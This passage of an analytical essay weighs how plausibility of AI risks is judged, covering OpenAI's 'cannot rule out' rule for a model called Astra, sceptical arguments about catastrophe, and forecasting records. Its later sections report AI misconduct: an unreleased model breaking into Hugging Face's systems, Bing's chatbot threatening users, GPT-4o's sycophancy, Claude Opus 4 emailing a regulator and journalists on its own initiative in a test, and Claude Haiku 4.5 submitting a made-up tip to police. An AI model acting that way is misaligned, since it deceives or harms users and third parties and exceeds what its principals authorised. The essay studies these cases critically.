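Goldstein, of Georgetown University's CSET, and Sastry, of OpenAI, propose a three-stage scheme that relies more on testing. It applies when someone worries that people might use an AI system for a particular harmful purpose. According to CSET's summary, the scheme covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research.

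In this scheme, testers establish plausibility by trying to get the system to do the harmful task, or something close to it, at least once. For example, a system that can design new harmless chemicals might plausibly design toxic ones. Goldstein and Sastry admit that "plausible enough" is a judgment with no standard measure. They suggest a safety margin, so that a system still counts as plausibly capable if it falls slightly short but better tools or further training could close the gap.

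Failing to get a system to do something is weak evidence that it can't. One study found that adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, so a week of failed attempts may reflect the testers' skill more than the model's ability. A negative result also applies only to the system tested, so testers would have to repeat the work for the next one. OpenAI's criterion doesn't have this problem, because a causal pathway can exist before any model is able to follow it.

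The performance stage removes dangers that are possible but make little practical difference. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the media, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that tested for an advantage over existing tools had less clear results. Such comparisons use experiments to address the same question as OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

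Performance tests can also make a danger look more serious. Researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators replied to the AI letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could cheaply fake public support for a policy.

Evidence of actual use corrects wrong guesses about who will use a technology and how. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. But Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that people who misuse a system usually try to conceal it, so investigators will see only some of the cases.

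Waiting for evidence of use is reasonable for phishing emails or fake letters, because the early cases do limited damage, but for a catastrophe it could mean waiting too long. OpenAI says in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework that new risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never happened.

The scheme also starts only once someone has named a harmful use. Goldstein and Sastry say the possible uses are almost endless and suggest consulting experts, past incidents, existing lists of risks and policymakers' concerns. They recognise that the assessment can be no better than the ideas people bring to it.

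### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it was "unable to rule out" the possibility.

Such cases arise partly because many tests can rule out that a model is above the threshold but can't confirm that it is. Suppose a test checks for a skill that any model above the threshold must have. A model that fails is below the threshold, provided the testers got its best performance, but one that passes might still lack other necessary skills. Say there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model is above the threshold, and 30% of models below it would also pass. After a pass, the chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%. The model is still probably below the threshold, but the company can no longer exclude the danger.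 As models improve and pass more of these tests, companies will face this situation more often.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

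OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Some of these precautions were a response to a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

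On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. Because OpenAI had already been treating the threshold as crossed, the stricter precautions began 25 days earlier than they otherwise would have. One case isn't enough to tell how often the rule will cause a false alarm, but a temporary pause does fairly little harm compared with leaving such a model poorly guarded for a month.

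The rule's protection also depends on what OpenAI must do once a model crosses the threshold. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI allowed some training and testing of Astra to continue under its new security requirements. The protection therefore depended on the quality of those requirements, which OpenAI wrote itself, quickly and while it wanted to resume work.

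DeepMind uses a similar rule to define its new level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when those abilities mean that, without further precautions, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI reviewer calls this notably vague because DeepMind doesn't say which tests would decide it. A strict reader could conclude that any capable model qualifies until somebody develops a convincing test, while a lenient one could rule out the danger based on a general impression.

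If OpenAI isn't sure whether a model has reached a cybersecurity threshold, it assumes that the model has. Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the company chooses which risks to track. OpenAI left autonomous replication off the tracked list when it lacked a mature threat model, and nuclear weapons when it could not fully study them, so neither has a threshold. Roger Boisjoly described a similar reversal before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers suddenly had to prove that the rocket was unsafe. OpenAI could give provisional thresholds to the few risks it already considers serious enough to be Research Categories, though it could not track every danger it is unable to rule out, because people can invent those without limit.

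## Do the arguments for calling AI catastrophe implausible hold up?

OpenAI left some dangers off its tracked list because it did not understand them well enough. Many people go further and think an AI catastrophe is too implausible to be worth studying. They usually mean an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

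In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, the AI researcher David Krueger collects eight rules of thumb that a busy person could use to dismiss the risk. Someone using them would object that only outsiders worry about it, that people who predict technological doom have a poor record, and that nobody has a concrete threat model. They would also object that the idea comes from science fiction, can't be tested, is too extreme, doesn't match researchers' experience of their own systems, and is too far off. Krueger thinks researchers may be right to use such rules at first, because even hearing an argument out takes time, but he doesn't think they should refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

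One safety researcher replied that six of Krueger's eight rules, all except those about outsiders and science fiction, still made him distinctly more sceptical even though he knew the arguments. Another complained that Krueger had written some of the rules as straw men, so neither side would learn much from them. The rule about personal experience is probably the most outdated, since it describes AI systems as "dumb as doorknobs".

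Some of these rules, together with others that sceptics often use, amount to six arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | AI catastrophe is a theme of fiction and has no precedent. Such things rarely happen. | It is implausible. |
| Mechanism | Someone can usually explain how a real danger would work. Nobody has done so here. | The danger is probably not real. |
| Track record | People have often predicted doom and been wrong. | They are probably wrong again. |
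| Many steps | A catastrophe needs several uncertain things to happen. The chance of all of them is tiny. | The risk is negligible. |
| No probability | Governments need well-founded probabilities to act on a risk. This risk has none. | Governments should not act on the estimates. |
| Attention | Attention is limited, and AI is harming people now. | People should focus on present harms. |

The arguments about probability and attention could be sound even if a catastrophe were fairly likely, because they concern what people should do about it.

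### Fiction and precedent

*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* offers a respectable version of what seems like a plain fallacy, rejecting an idea because it has appeared in a film. People hear about good ideas from many sources but tend to hear about bad ideas only if those ideas are entertaining. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are sound, and fiction writers use a tenth of the sound ideas and a tenth of the unsound ones. A reader hears all the sound ideas, because experts discuss them, but hears unsound ones only through fiction. Of the 100 ideas this reader meets in fiction, only 10 are sound, whereas the 90 ideas the reader meets only outside fiction are all sound. For this reader, an idea's appearance in fiction therefore counts against it, even though the writers didn't prefer unsound ideas.

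This only helps someone who knows nothing else about the idea. A commenter on the post points out that where an idea came from adds little once the reader has examined the reasons for it. The post's author still finds the case for existential risk at least as strong as the case from ridicule.

*Current AI harms are also sci-fi* answers the objection that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction by pointing to current uses of AI that fiction described first. In a 1958 story, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition under a nephew's name and wins. In 2022 an AI-generated image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges hadn't realised what it was. In another 1958 story, the authorities arrest a man for a murder he hasn't planned because a computer predicted it. Anyone who dismisses future dangers because they resemble fiction would also have had to dismiss AI art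 and predictive policing.

A commenter there makes a better version of the objection. Some catastrophe scenarios depend on other things that so far exist only in fiction, such as advanced nanotechnology or "backdoors" in the human mind. People who find these scenarios convincing may do so because they have read about them so often. That is a good reason to be wary of those scenarios, but it doesn't apply to one in which an AI system uses cyberattacks and bribes.

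The lack of a precedent seems more serious. According to the *Formalizing* post, the total value of what people consume has risen for about 12,000 years, through plagues and wars, and a catastrophe would have to break that trend. However, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave about the colliders. The trend is also a questionable reason for comfort, because the model behind the post's curve breaks down in 2047 and makes no predictions beyond that year.

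A resemblance to fiction can justify putting an idea near the bottom of a reading list, but not rejecting it after reading about it. Anyone who rejects it then for that reason is probably relying on the absurdity heuristic.

### Has anyone described a mechanism?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual argument as a chain of claims and looks for weaknesses in it. The first claim is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, because companies would find goal-directed systems useful and training might produce them even if nobody intended it. The essay shows that people have proposed a mechanism for catastrophe, and that each part of it is open to dispute.

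In the later stages that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe results, and recovery fails. A permanent loss of influence could also happen without any disaster, if institutions gradually handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Neither route requires an AI system to be conscious or to hate anyone. They add that each transition needs its own evidence and that many scenarios depend on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated. Extinction is especially hard to explain, because people live in scattered places under very different conditions and some would probably adapt.

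AI catastrophe is plausible in the first sense, because there is a causal pathway to it. In the everyday sense, its plausibility depends on how well each step fits what people know, and the sceptics have much more to object to. Adam Gleave, for example, doubted that an AI system starting with no resources or legal protection could defeat all of humanity. He was one of four relatively optimistic researchers whose 2019 interviews Rohin Shah summarised in his newsletter.

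Critics can also dismiss a general description of a danger as vague, but each added name, date or method makes it less probable and more like one of Schneier's movie plots. A prediction can be reasonable without such details. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But the beginner can look up the champion's past games, and nobody has a comparable record for an AI system trying to overpower humanity.

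The most systematic evidence for the sceptics comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), a review of the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, the three reviewers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates and screened the rest by abstract, which left 110. While reading these, they dropped another 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

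Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Authors often left artificial general intelligence (AGI) poorly defined, and many linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire either. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. Almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence do not account for physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

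The reviewers conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" more than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. That goes further than their evidence, which shows that many authors argued badly. Bad arguments mean low strength of knowledge, but a badly defended claim can still be true. Some of the weaknesses also don't matter to the routes that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. For example, a paper's errors about machine consciousness don't weaken the case for a danger that doesn't require it.

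The sample is a bigger problem. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous, although they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their rule excludes Grace's essay, which is among the more careful attempts to state the argument and criticise it. It also excludes many sceptics. Bareis and colleagues found few critical voices and suggest that the critics publish elsewhere, which they acknowledge as a limitation. We can't tell whether a wider search would have made the case look stronger or weaker. The review is good evidence about the 81 papers it covers, but a reader who wants to know whether anyone has a decent argument would have to look beyond them.

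### What failed prophecies prove

Robin Hanson, an economist whom Shah's newsletter also covers, makes a sophisticated version of the argument from past errors. He expected human-level AI to take centuries because progress in most fields is gradual and earlier AI booms came to little. That forecast is much harder to defend in 2026, but it is still reasonable to start as he does, by asking how similar predictions turned out before examining the details of this one. The *Formalizing* post adds that even very good theories often fail for reasons nobody foresaw. A commenter gives the example of Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse.

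Most people make the point more simply, by naming a fear that came to nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander answers a version about coffee, which some people once considered dangerous. One failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, and people can just as easily name dangers that others took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The sceptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so. Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms could not settle which is more common, because critics had picked the cases.

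Alexander applies the same standard to his own side. People who worry about AI like to mention that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction. That proves no more than the coffee story does. At best, such examples are reminders to be less certain. Alexander also notes that the coffee warning had some basis, since kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution and people did plan revolutions in them.

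Even if every past prediction of human extinction has failed, the chance that the next one is right may not be very low. Suppose people have made 100 comparable predictions, all of them wrong. Counting zero successes as half an event, as the Westinghouse engineers did for solar flares, gives the next prediction a 1 in 200 chance of being right, which is too high to ignore when human extinction is at stake. With 10,000 comparable predictions, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, so the estimate depends on whether predictions by street-corner prophets are comparable to those by computer scientists.

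Past predictions of catastrophe have a poor record, which is a fair reason to start out doubtful and to ask for better evidence than a clever theory. But nobody can use that record, or any other base rate, to determine which warnings to discard.

### Multiplying the steps

The argument from many steps looks like simple arithmetic. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things, with these invented probabilities:

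1. Developers build an AI system that can outplan people (50%).
2. It pursues goals that conflict with ours (40%).
3. Tests and safeguards miss the problem (30%).
4. People fail to stop the system once it acts (30%).
5. The damage is permanent (50%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.9%, so the whole chain is improbable even though each step looked fairly likely. With ten such steps, the result would be far smaller. Doing this calculation helps correct the tendency to find a detailed story convincing.

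The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, but people often judge the steps separately. If a system has already fooled the people testing it, it is probably good at hiding its plans, so the chance that they fail to stop it might be 60% instead of 30%. The chance that the damage is then permanent might be 80%. Those two changes raise the total to 2.9%.

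Sienicki and Sienicki name three possible routes besides a system with conflicting goals: deliberate misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes companies into unsafe decisions. For simplicity, assume that all four routes need the same first step, and that after that step each has the same chance as the original chain, independently of the others.

| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
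|---|---|
| One route, steps judged separately | 0.9% |
| One route, later steps likelier after safeguards fail | 2.9% |
| Four routes, steps judged separately | 3.5% |
| Four routes, later steps likelier after safeguards fail | 10.6% |
| One route, but early trouble prompts a strong response | 0.3% |

Dependence can also lower the risk, as the last row shows. If minor failures alarm people enough to cut the chance in step four to 10%, the total falls to 0.3%. Shah was optimistic in 2019 mainly for this reason. He expected problems to show up early and researchers to fix them, since nobody wants an AI system that works against its owner.

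Paul Christiano, another of the interviewed researchers, gives probably the best defence of this argument. He describes many "saving throws", or ways the case for doom could fail. There may be no problem, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would avert the disaster, so sceptics can also list alternative routes to safety.

Christiano still estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 10% if people who focus on the long-term future did nothing further, and at 70% if AI abilities made a sudden leap. Both accepted the point about uncertain steps, but neither's estimate was low enough to justify dropping the scenario.

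People who get a tiny figure have usually chosen tiny inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its scenarios from four component probabilities and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate them. Multiplying is still useful because it makes people say which step they doubt, but the result is no more reliable than the inputs. Changing a few assumptions moved the table's result between 0.3% and 10.6%.

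### Can anyone put a number on it?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability estimate and find each inadequate for extinction by AI. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with data on small asteroid impacts to estimate the rate of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. The third way is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

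In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A forecaster's good track record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of remote risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with 95% confidence under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote risk and still keep an excellent reputation.

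The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This is true of predictions that can be checked within a year or two, but less so of predictions about extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give.

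A better reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either. A team that wanted to drop the scenario for falling below a cutoff would need the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor say is unavailable. They don't claim that the risk is negligible. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would increase the danger. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be so sure that restrictions would increase the danger when so much else is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue for that claim elsewhere, but the unreliability of the estimates can't establish it.

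### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, over the five years to 2030.

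For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. If nothing changes, the average probability they gave catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, the average was lower for every risk but still at least 5%.

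| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are less surprising given the broad definition of catastrophe, which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. In forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

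Saeri and colleagues emailed a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, invited people nominated by participants, let others put themselves forward on a public form, and approached people through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by nomination, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its risks, as the researchers acknowledge. Experts also rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially concerned, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

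The form may also have raised the lowest figures. It had a separate "catastrophic" box for every risk, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people give some weight to any category they can see. An unsure expert might have put five points there to avoid writing zero.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will occur. The experts did not estimate that, and the outcomes are probably correlated. With 24 risks at 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent, but 5% if they always occurred together. Many of the categories also overlap, so one AI-assisted attack could count under several.

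The study gives some support to the claim that people who work on AI risk don't regard large-scale harm as far-fetched. It can't show that they are right, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that averaging 272 guesses doesn't turn them into a measurement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas AI researchers asked the same question gave answers from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement doesn't amount to a measurement either, since they were probably trained on many of the same human estimates.

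### Does it distract from present harms?

Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is scarce, so attention given to one possible future leaves less for other problems. They are concerned about the power of large technology companies, dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also suspect that companies have a motive for presenting their products as powerful enough to end the world, since doing so is sure to get attention and may make the companies more valuable.

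Critics who say that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms have good evidence that such talk reached politicians. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. A California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made companies test their models for catastrophic risks. But this evidence doesn't show that present harms lost attention. To show that, the critics would have to estimate how much attention those harms would have received otherwise. General worry about AI might even have increased it.

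The Delphi study suggests that the two groups of concerns overlap somewhat. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to name the three risks that worried them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Power centralisation is also one of the problems Bareis and colleagues want people to discuss. Some precautions address both groups of concerns too. For example, a rule requiring developers to report serious failures would help a regulator worried about discrimination as well as one worried about loss of control.

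An argument deserves extra checking if the person making it profits from it, but that doesn't make it false. Sceptics can have motives too, since an AI researcher who accepted the danger might have to conclude that their own career was doing harm.

Hanson's version of this argument is harder to answer because it concerns timing. He thought perhaps a hundred people should work on the problem, but expected most early effort to be wasted, because researchers would achieve much more once they had a concrete design to study. He also feared that thousands of "fans" would predict doom too confidently, and that people would stop listening when it didn't happen. Shah agreed with nearly all of this, even though it implied that he should perhaps change jobs. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion because so few people were working on the problem, and he thought a concerted effort could halve the risk.

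In the rule for deciding whether to study a scenario, p × L × r > c, this dispute is about r, the share of the loss that a study would avert, and c, the study's cost. It doesn't affect p, the scenario's probability. It can justify spending less on catastrophic risk, or spending later, but it doesn't justify calling the risk implausible.

### What the two sides disagree about

People who argue about AI risk in public often seem to talk past each other. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out where the two sides' reasoning diverges. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements into conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. The models then compared optimistic arguments with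 pessimistic ones and classified each point of conflict. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content.

There were 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the opposing arguments, and how often it was a root of the disagreement, meaning a conflict that didn't just follow from another one.

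| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides often discussed present facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Values also caused fewer conflicts than one might expect, since hardly anyone defends extinction. Koçak and colleagues report that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, reached a similar conclusion. However, the models had to infer many values that speakers left unstated, and guests on one podcast are not typical of experts.

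Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it.

Koçak and colleagues compare two guests in detail. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the danger is overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely. LeCun expects AI abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to counter bad ones. He points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that a system that keeps modifying itself would have to never make an error, and that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

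LeCun makes specific claims about the speed of progress and the chances of recovery, and researchers can look for evidence against them. His position doesn't depend on how much the danger resembles a film or how many past predictions of disaster were wrong. His case would be weaker if abilities began to jump unexpectedly, or if defensive systems regularly lost to attacking ones. If AI systems became much more capable and neither of these things happened, Yampolskiy's case would be weaker.

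## How have plausibility judgments about AI turned out so far?

Enough time has passed to check some older judgments about AI against events. The best evidence comes from questions written down before anyone knew the answers, since people who collect warnings afterward tend to pick the ones that came true.

### Forecasts of ability and of harm

The 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to agree about extinction also included short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by the time it was written. Four of them concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and one was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school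 students, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

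A team that dropped every scenario below 5% would have dropped the Olympiad result if it used the superforecasters' estimate and kept it if it used the experts'. Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off despite their better general record. But faster progress in language models raised all four results, so the forecasters were probably surprised by one large development rather than four separate ones.

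They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

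Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is a point in favour of plausibility filters. But on the four AI questions, the same rule would have meant predicting no progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about harm as well as AI ability. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.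 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from three companies now outperform human experts on the test.

By their own stated views, then, the experts should already have been using the higher figure. But a high score on a written test is only one step towards an epidemic, and a later experiment tested a step closer to the harm. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks used in reconstructing a virus, including growing human cells and producing a harmless virus. All had the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

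| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were about four. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, but it does rule out a success rate close to 27%. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because experts find it hard to remember being beginners. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups are noisy.

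When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop of that size seems about right for one trial of models that are now old. The forecasters also said in advance what would change their minds, which few people who argue about AI risk do. If a future trial showed AI raising the success rate from 5% to 25%, they would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

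Together, these studies suggest that people underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests and overestimated what a novice could do with AI in a laboratory. A filter applied to the whole scenario, "a novice uses AI to make a virus", would mix these two errors together.

### Complaints that came before the trouble

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023. Within days, it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

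A user had reported something similar almost three months earlier. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023), the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed to a November 2022 post on Microsoft's public support forum complaining that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot, which it had been testing in a few countries. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You are either foolish or hopeless."

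The post described the later problem well, so it is better evidence than a vague complaint. But nobody outside Microsoft knows whether anyone responsible for the product read it. If they did, they may have thought it was a rare glitch in an early version, or believed it and launched anyway because Google was about to release a competitor. Support forums also receive many complaints, and most of them do not predict anything.

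On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people who were angry or acting on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and none explicitly named sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

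Nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought sycophancy implausible. The company overrode its testers' doubts because they were vague and the evidence for release was numerical. Its requirement that a catastrophic risk be measurable before it is tracked could fail in the same way. After the episode, OpenAI said it would block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the evidence is qualitative. This is sensible, but testers may well have felt that several earlier versions were slightly off too. Without a record of those doubts, OpenAI can't know how many good releases the new policy would delay for each bad one it stops.

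### Behaviour that looked contrived

In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model worked for an invented drug company. It had access to the company's files and email, and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. When it found evidence that managers were falsifying the results of a clinical trial, it wrote to the US drug regulator and copied in journalists, though none of the recipients was real.

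Many people were alarmed, and others called the test contrived. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, stressed that the behaviour appeared only when testers gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. He was right, and this is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's chatbot.

Seventeen months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described real websites where its models had taken unintended actions. One of the sites belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached the police site, which collects tips about unsolved murders, and submitted a tip. Prokerala's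 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

| | Drug company test, 2025 | Police tip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Invented | Real |
| Content | Evidence the model had found | Made up |
| Likely reason | To expose wrongdoing | To complete an example task |
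| Instructions | Act boldly | Invent and perform tasks |
| Who designed the situation | Testers | Nobody, the page was random |

In both cases a model sent the authorities a report that nobody had asked for, but the cases have little else in common. The worry in 2025 was that a model might decide its user was a criminal and act on its own judgment. Haiku 4.5 had no suspect and no evidence, and seems to have filled in a form simply because one was available. Citing the false tip as proof that the whistleblowing test was realistic overstates the similarity between the two cases.

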